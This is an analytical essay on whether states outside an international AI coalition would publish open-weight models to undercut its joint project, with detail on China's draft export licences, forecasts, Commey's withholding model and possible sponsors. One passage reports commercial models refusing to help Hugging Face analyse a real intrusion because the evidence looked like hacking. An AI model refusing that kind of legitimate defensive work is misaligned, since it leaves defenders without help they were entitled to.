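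It also works poorly unless every developer does it. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro scores 81% on the company's own hacking test, while DeepSeek's smaller V4.1 Flash scores 85.7%, according to ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

Weakening an open model also makes it less effective at undercutting a rival. On ExploitGym, another hacking test, K3.1 Pro scores 20.7% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 42.4%. The seller of a strong closed model could therefore keep charging governments and banks high prices to find flaws in their software. If a sponsor removed every dangerous ability from its model, a joint project would keep some of its most valuable customers.

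### When the sponsor takes the lead

While the sponsor is behind the joint project, it has no lead to lose by releasing a model. If it were six months ahead and published its best model, the project could study the design, build on the weights and catch up almost at once.

A leading sponsor could keep its lead by publishing an older model. If it waited six months, its free model would be about as good as the project's paid one, which would still push the price down. It would have to resist pressure from its own developers, who could sell the older model instead.

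China has begun to guard technologies in which it thinks it leads. A commentary in HK01, a Hong Kong news outlet, welcomes the draft for this reason. It argues that Chinese export policy used to be defensive and now protects the country's "family assets", giving Beijing a counterweight to American chip controls. The commentary overstates China's position in AI. In early November K3.1 Pro ranked first among open models but 13th overall on Agent Arena, which scores models on how they handle users' real tasks.

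A model may meet the draft's third condition by placing tenth in a single ranking. If Beijing enforced the condition strictly, it could start protecting Chinese models while they were still behind the best American ones.

### Closure, or the power to close

China may have started to close its models in 2026. The ministry discussed foreign downloads with developers and then drafted licences for the strongest models. Alibaba, which has published the most models, kept its flagship private. The licence thresholds for size and computation are fixed, so they will cover more models as developers build bigger ones. If the largest Chinese training run grew 2.5-fold each year, it would reach the computation threshold of 10^26 operations in less than two years. None of Z.ai's or DeepSeek's models had 2 trillion parameters in October, but ChinaTalk expects their next ones to exceed that size.

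Beijing may instead want the power to close models later, with no present plan to use it. Under the draft, licences would be automatic for exactly the kind of release that a state trying to close models would want to stop. Global Times emphasised this, but it is a state newspaper. Moonshot's release of K3.1 Pro is better evidence, because the model is above the threshold and came out while the ministry was still collecting comments. However, Moonshot may have hurried. The draft exempts models that are already public, which ChinaTalk sees as an incentive to publish before the rules become final.

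The second reading fits the evidence better so far. Officials are not known to have refused to let any company publish its weights, and Alibaba began to withhold its best models a year before the draft. But a state that requires a licence, even an automatic one, can later delay it, attach conditions or refuse it without writing a new rule. Chinese developers therefore can't promise users that the next model will be open, and a foreign company that depends on free Chinese models has reason to keep an alternative ready.

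If the final catalogue keeps the automatic licences and officials grant them within days, little will have changed for open models. A long delay or a refusal for a purely civilian model would be strong evidence of a move towards closed models.

### A forecast of late 2028

Kotasthane and colleagues predicted in August 2026 that China would probably begin to restrict its models in late 2028. They argue that three things have to happen first, roughly in this order:

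- **Consolidation.** Hundreds of Chinese developers shrink to between five and eight large ones, few enough for Beijing to coordinate.
- **Lock-in.** Foreign companies come to depend so heavily on Chinese clouds and models that they would stay and pay if the free models stopped.
- **Saturation.** American developers have lost most of their power over prices, and other countries' open models are strong enough to keep it that way without China's help.

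They consider the first under way, the second at an early stage and the third not yet reached. Qwen has more than 200,000 derivative models on Hugging Face and accounts for about 40% of new ones. They distinguish this from lock-in, which they think needs another 12 to 18 months of growth in Chinese cloud services.

The ministries published their draft ten weeks after the forecast, when none of the three conditions (consolidation, lock-in and saturation) had been fully met. Consolidation seems to matter less than the forecast suggested, because Beijing can restrict only the strongest models without coordinating hundreds of companies. Customers who can switch models by changing a line of code may never be locked in. The conditions describe when closing models would be profitable, but the ministry's main stated reason for controlling AI was security, and a government worried about hacking has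 no reason to wait for lock-in or saturation.

Kotasthane and his co-authors also predicted four forms that restrictions might take. Each had a partial counterpart by early December.

| Form predicted | Closest event in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Companies publish weights six months after they start selling access | Moonshot waited about twelve days with K3.1 Pro |
| Large models need a licence for use abroad and small ones stay free | The draft sets thresholds but promises automatic licences for open releases, while Alibaba closed its flagship and promised smaller open models |
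| Published weights lack some abilities that the paid service has | Moonshot and Tencent reduced hacking abilities, but Moonshot did so in training, so its paid service lacks them too |
| Members of Chinese-led bodies get better access | The ministry promises easier technology exports between WAICO members |

The draft may already have made the forecast out of date, depending on what counts as a restriction. Compulsory registration began two years earlier than forecast. But the forecast was mainly about foreigners losing free access to the best Chinese models, and so far that has happened only where companies such as Alibaba chose to withhold them. Late 2028 now looks rather late for the first government refusal, though Beijing could still wait that long or longer.

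Restricting access to its models would give China leverage only until developers in other countries offered a replacement. Kotasthane and colleagues think Beijing could use access as a bargaining tool if those developers needed 12 to 18 months to catch up. If they needed only a few months, China would lose its users and gain little.

### What China controls in solar power

The same paper uses solar panels to argue that restrictions would be costly. China dominates the solar industry and has never restricted panel exports, because it makes its money by selling panels everywhere. Cutting off foreign buyers would have lost the market to other producers and left Chinese factories idle. The authors think restricting AI models would similarly drive users away from Chinese clouds. One important difference, in their view, is that an installed panel keeps working whatever its maker does, while a model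 needs updates and support.

That difference is smaller for open weights, since a downloaded model also keeps working after its developer stops publishing. Both models and solar panels become less competitive as better ones appear. More importantly, a Chinese factory earns money on each panel it exports, whereas Moonshot earns nothing when someone downloads K3.1 Pro to run on their own machines.

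Announcement No. 48 complicates the comparison because it proposes export controls on 12 technologies for making solar panels and their materials, but leaves finished panels free to be exported. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer considers the solar rules stricter than those for AI because they also cover some factory equipment and offer no exemptions or easier licences. HK01's commentary attributes the proposed controls to China's past experience, when its exports of solar technology and production lines helped create its own competitors.

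China's solar policy is therefore to sell the product and keep the means of making it. For an AI developer, the closest equivalent is to sell access and keep the weights, since anyone who has the weights can supply the same service and build new models from them. If Beijing treated AI as it now proposes to treat solar power, it would encourage Chinese companies to sell cheap access worldwide and stop them from publishing their best models.

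## Whether outside states would do this to a joint project

A state that sold cheap access worldwide and kept its weights at home would not be making spoiler releases. To predict that some state would instead publish models in order to undercut a joint project, one has to accept five premises:

1. A state outside the coalition can get near the frontier.
2. Publishing its models would hurt the project.
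3. The releases would hurt the project more than they cost the sponsor.
4. The sponsor could not do better by selling its models, joining the project or bargaining with it.
5. Some state would pay even though others would benefit for free.

The conclusion is less likely than any single premise. If each of the five premises independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about one in three.

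### Getting near the frontier

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats the United States and China as the only two countries where developers build frontier models. China therefore meets the first premise today, but it might not if a coalition controlled the chip supply and made its own model hard to copy.

Copying a stronger model's answers works less well on long tasks, as Taboga explains. The copy learns what to do in situations that the stronger model gets into, but not how to recover from its own mistakes. If it has a probability ε of making a mistake at each step, the chance of at least one mistake in T steps is 1 − (1 − ε)^T. With a 1% chance per step, that comes to 63% over 100 steps. Developers are also trying to prevent copying. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), in October 2026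 Anthropic stopped letting users alter the earlier parts of a conversation, which makes the model's reasoning harder to extract.

Chinese developers have nevertheless kept up in hacking, where AISI had warned that they might not. In September 2026, an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China cites this finding. The developer competes with Z.ai and may want Washington to act against it, but the US standards agency NIST also called Z.ai's model the most capable open model yet at hacking.

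### What a free model does to a coalition

Companies can quickly lose customers to a free model. Taboga mentions a startup, Lindy, that reportedly saved several million dollars by moving all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek. A joint project might have few such customers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership in which allied governments commit capital at the start and the project could promise in advance to buy the next generation of chips. It compares this to the Joint Strike Fighter, a combat aircraft that companies from several countries build together. A free model limits what a project can charge, but that does little harm if the project's members have already paid.

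A free model could lead members to leave a tax-funded project. Suppose a country contributes $1 billion a year and gets $1.5 billion in benefits from the project's model. If a free model would give it $800 million of those benefits anyway, membership adds only $700 million, so the country would be better off leaving. The remaining members would then have to pay more or accept a smaller project.

Some possible members already build on free Chinese models. Besides Rakuten's model, the Japanese government has funded one from the lab Abeja that is based on Alibaba's Qwen, according to Homeland Security Newswire. A government could still stay in the project to avoid depending on Chinese developers, much as European governments paid for Galileo although GPS was free.

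A project run for security rather than sales might keep its best model from the public. It would then have no prices to protect, but an outside state's open-weight release could still destroy its lead. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a contest between attackers who exploit software flaws and defenders who repair them. In that contest, public release leads to a race in which both sides keep improving, while a temporary gap in ability protects the defenders. The paper relied on a panel of language models to estimate the abilities of real ones, so its numbers are weak evidence. The mechanism is still plausible, and it makes a security project more vulnerable to such a release than one run mainly for revenue.

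Safety testing creates a similar problem. If a project plans to test a model for a year and a sponsor publishes an equally good one six months into the tests, the members have to decide whether to finish testing while everyone else uses the sponsor's model. They may rush the tests even if the project hasn't lost any customers.

### Commey's model of withholding

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) analyses when keeping an AI model private is good for society. The paper assumes a laboratory already has a system that is useful for both attack and defence. The laboratory can control access, give selected defenders a head start before publishing, publish the weights with safeguards, or publish them with almost none.

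Commey divides the people affected into three groups: sophisticated adversaries, such as hostile states; defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain widely used software; and opportunistic attackers. If the laboratory withholds its model, the first two groups can look for a substitute, while opportunistic attackers mostly wait until something is free and easy to use. Commey calculates welfare as the model's benefits minus its harm, giving later years less weight, and subtracts a one-off penalty because nobody can recall published weights.

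In the model, each group finds a substitute at a constant rate of λ per year, so the probability that it has found none after t years is e^(−λt). Commey's starting values for λ are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so their average waits are about 13 and 17 months. After a year of withholding, 61% of the adversaries would have a substitute but only 50% of the defenders. Immediate release would give access to the remaining 39% of adversaries and 50% of defenders. Withholding therefore gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

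That alone does not make release the better policy, because opportunistic attackers would gain almost the full benefit of the model. Commey compared the four policies at his starting values and then at 2,048 other combinations of values.

| Policy | Welfare at the starting values (higher is better) | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Head start for defenders, then release | −1.067 | 31.3% |
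| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Open weights with few restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The shares depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of cases when he narrowed the ranges and in 32.3% when he widened them.

Commey's model can be used to see how a state sponsor would affect a joint project that withholds its AI model for safety, although it includes neither a sponsor nor a joint project. Free models from elsewhere raise λ, the rate at which sophisticated adversaries find substitutes. In Commey's results, controlled access is best in 25.3% of cases when adversaries find substitutes slowly and in 12.9% when they find them fast. A sponsor can therefore weaken the case for withholding the project's model even if it wins no customers.

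Free models would also make a head start less useful to defenders. At Commey's starting values, a defender takes about five months on average to put the model to work. If the project gives defenders the model a year early, a defender has a 70% chance of being protected before an adversary finds a substitute. That chance falls to 55% if free models cut the adversary's average wait from 13 months to six. Open models currently lag by about six months, but Commey warns that a lag between release dates is not the same as the time an adversary needs to get something usable.

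A sponsor's release can also help the coalition's own defenders. After an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but they refused because the evidence looked like hacking. Hugging Face finished the analysis on its own machines with Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

Commey calls the values in his model illustrative. Nobody has measured how long adversaries need to find a substitute, how quickly defenders turn access into protection, or how much harm opportunistic attackers would do. He also assumes that a substitute is either adequate or useless, and that the groups search independently. He ranks policies by their effect on everyone, whereas a sponsor would mostly count effects on itself. Commey says a developer may publish too readily when this makes a competitor's product cheap and others suffer the misuse. A sponsor that wanted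 to hurt a coalition would have the same bias.

### Whether the damage is worth the cost

The third premise compares the wrong things, because the project's loss is not the sponsor's gain. A sponsor might spend $600 million a year, as much as Z.ai or MiniMax spends on research. If its models cost the project $2 billion in sales but the project saves $500 million by using the ideas in them, the project's net loss is $1.5 billion, two and a half times what the sponsor spends. A sponsor that wants nothing else from the release would still break even only if each dollar the project loses is worth at least 40 cents to the sponsor.

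A state that saw the coalition as a military threat might consider damage to the joint project worth at least what it spent on the open-weight model. A state that only wanted business for its own companies would judge the spending by how many customers they gained, which could be few because anyone can host the model. If the coalition's governments made up the lost revenue and the research continued, even a hostile state might achieve very little.

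Damage to a security project's lead is harder to price, and attackers could turn the published model on the sponsor too.

An open-weight release may be worthwhile for other reasons, even if hurting the joint project would not justify it alone. Chinese developers have several commercial reasons to publish their models, so a joint project would probably face free Chinese models, and be damaged by them, even if the Chinese government placed no value on hurting it.

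### Selling, joining or bargaining

The fourth premise looks weakest for China, the state that most clearly meets the first. Its draft export rules would leave companies free to sell access over the internet. The rules would extend a list that in recent years has mainly covered technologies in which China's dominance gives it leverage, such as rare-earth processing, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). A government that adds AI models to such a list is at least considering whether it would gain more by holding them back.

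The House committees believe that China has already begun to profit from its open models. They cite the new licence terms for large commercial users, and quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who want to combine "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Those researchers want lasting customers, and a sponsor with that aim would give models away to attract users, then stop once enough of them depended on the models.

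Some customers will not send their data to a Chinese company but will run a Chinese model on their own machines, so publishing a model's weights reaches customers that selling access does not. A sponsor could do both by selling access to its best model and publishing the weights of an older one.

A state that joined the project would lose most of its reason to undercut it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* puts the United States in charge, which China would be unlikely to accept. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have the United States and China jointly lead a coalition to prevent the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). China would then be protecting the agreement, so any undercutting would have to come from a third state.

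A state can also threaten to release a model's weights and ask for something in return for holding them back. It may gain more from the threat than from the release, since it has nothing left to withhold once the weights are out. European governments could not use the prospect of a rival satellite system to get better terms from Intelsat because their technology was too weak. A state with a model six months behind the project's would have a credible threat.

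### Who pays when others benefit for free

Suppose a release costs 10 units and two outside states would each gain 6 from it. Together they would gain 12, so the release is worth making. But a state that paid for it alone would lose 4, so neither state does.

If the release costs 10 and is worth 12 to one state and 6 to the other, the first state pays for it and gains 2, while the other gains 6 without paying. If the release is worth 12 to both, each would gain by paying for it alone but would rather wait for the other to pay, and they could wait until the model is no longer useful.

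Two states that each gain 6 can solve the problem by each promising to pay 5 if the other does too. Each then gains 1, and a state that backs out gets nothing. This is harder with more states. If ten states would each gain 1.2 and agree to pay 1 each, one can drop out and keep the full 1.2, because the other nine would still pay when their share rises only to 1.11. If two drop out, the share rises to 1.25, which is more than each state gains, and the release fails.

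Of the outside states, China has by far the most to gain from strong Chinese models, and its companies already publish them at their investors' expense. A second free model does further damage to the joint project only if it is better than the first, cheaper to run or good at something different. Another state that disliked the coalition would therefore gain little by funding a model weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot's investors already pay for.

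### Possible sponsors

| State | Distance from the frontier | Policy on open models | Main reason to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Open models four to seven months behind | Promotes them, but proposes licences for the strongest | Could earn more by selling access |
| Gulf states | No frontier developer | The United Arab Emirates has funded and published models since 2023 | Need American chips |
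| Russia | No frontier developer | AI strategy stresses technological independence | Cannot buy the chips, and can use Chinese models for free |
| United States, against a coalition of middle powers | Has the leading closed models | Supports open models and exports to allies | Its own companies sell closed models |

The Gulf states have the money to fund open-weight models. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre, published its first large Falcon model in 2023. But the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia need American licences to import advanced chips. If the coalition included the United States, a Gulf state that sponsored open-weight releases to undercut the project would risk losing the chips it needs for its next model. It could more easily use its money to buy a stake in the project.

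Russia has a stronger motive than China to hurt a Western project but much less ability. The November 2026 American rule on renting chips abroad covers both countries, as VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* notes. Russia could pay to adapt a Chinese open model, for instance to make it better at hacking, but that would do little to undercut the project's general model.

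The United States would be an outside state if Europe and other middle powers built a project like the Centre for Future Generations' CERN for AI, and it already has a policy that could undercut such a project. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 describes open models as strategically valuable because they could become the standard in some areas of business and in research worldwide. According to Commey, the plan also supports wider access to computing power and exports of the full range of American AI technology to allies. American companies have published several models, including Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron and Reflection AI's Beam.

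The House committees want the government to go further with a "national American open-weight initiative" that would give developers public computing power, shared facilities for testing models, and lawful access to American frontier models for training, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. If Washington paid for this, the models could take users from a European project too. But the committees aim to replace Chinese models and would want the initiative whether or not Europe had a project, so the models would not be spoiler releases.

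There is little sign that Washington wants to harm European efforts. AMD, an American chipmaker, is helping to pay for EFAI. A middle-power coalition should still expect American competition, and it could not easily call the United States hostile for giving useful models away.

### Keeping the models out of members' markets

The coalition could reduce the damage by keeping the sponsor's models out of its members' markets. In the example above, free models cost the project $2 billion in sales. If 80% of those sales were in member countries and the members excluded the models completely, the project would lose only $400 million. It could still use the published ideas to save $500 million, so it would come out $100 million ahead and the sponsor would have wasted its money. However, the members' own companies would have to pay for models they could have had for free.

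American policy in 2026 shows how reluctant governments are to ban foreign open-weight models. After Kimi K3 appeared, officials considered procurement limits and security warnings instead of an outright ban, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). The Commerce Department had considered adding Chinese developers to its Entity List in 2025, which would have blocked American companies from using their technology without a licence. Z.ai is on the list, but by mid-October 2026 the department had not added other developers over distillation. The government did ban DeepSeek from federal civilian systems in October.

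In November, Trump administration officials were discussing whether to make US companies publicly disclose their use of Chinese AI models. NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters story, describes the idea as a way to discourage such use without angering industry or Beijing. The three most used models on OpenRouter in October were Chinese, and a US government website had used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

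The House committees propose stronger measures, including bans in federal systems, in work for federal contractors and in sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Even these measures would leave most private companies free to use Chinese models. The committees' Republican chairs will also lose their posts in January 2027, because Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan push for tighter chip controls, which are separate from bans on models.

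Pressure can work without a ban. Cursor, a programming tool that built one of its models on Kimi K2.5, told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open models because of geopolitical risk. But its new owner, SpaceX, also makes the Grok models, so Cursor has a ready replacement that other companies may lack.

Complete exclusion would be very hard to enforce. The committees point out that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin. They expect models to be harder to trace than the telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls on open models can work only at certain points. A coalition would probably have to focus on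 large cloud companies, government suppliers and operators of critical infrastructure.

The coalition would also have to keep every member committed to a ban. If nine members banned the free model and the tenth did not, companies in the tenth would have cheaper AI than their competitors, so each member would be tempted to allow it.

Chinese experts told a state-run newspaper that an American ban would expose weaknesses in the American industry and would not halt China's progress, according to *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026). They have an obvious interest in saying so, but a ban on use does not stop a sponsor from developing models or publishing them elsewhere. It therefore offers little protection to a security project, because the people of most concern to the project would ignore the ban.

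A broad ban could even make sponsorship cheaper. In an earlier example, a leading company could earn $5 billion a year from a closed model and $1 billion from an open one, so it would want $4 billion to keep publishing. Suppose $3 billion of the closed model's revenue would come from the coalition's members, while all of the open model's revenue would come from elsewhere. If the members ban both, the company could earn only $2 billion from a closed model, so the state would need to pay it only $1 billion to keep publishing.

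### Offering the sponsor access

The coalition could instead offer the outside state access to the project on condition that it stops publishing strong models. The state described earlier, which spends $1 billion on a release that it values at $1.1 billion, gains only $100 million, so it should accept any access worth more than that. If the release would cost the project $1.5 billion, a wide range of terms would leave both sides better off.

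The offer fails if the state mainly wants the project to collapse (Stedman would call such a state a total spoiler). It could also encourage other states to start publishing models to get the same offer. The sponsor could also use its access to distil the project's model. The coalition can reduce these risks by offering the same terms to every outside state before any of them has sponsored a release, and by limiting how much each can use the model.

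Anyone can check whether a company has published a model's weights, but it is harder to know whether its government was responsible. An agreement would therefore have to hold each government responsible for every strong open-weight model its companies release. Beijing could take on that responsibility more easily than most governments, since its draft rules would require licences for the largest models. If a state broke the agreement, the project could withdraw that state's access but could not undo the release.

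Under Forethought's plan, outside countries would be asked not to train frontier models. A Gulf state with no frontier developer would give up little. China would have to stop DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba from developing their best models in return for restricted access to a foreign one, and would almost certainly refuse.

A delay would be easier to accept. If Chinese developers agreed to wait a year before publishing each model, they could sell access to it in the meantime, as Moonshot did for eleven days with Kimi K3. The project would keep its lead over third countries for longer, and Chinese companies would earn more than they do now.
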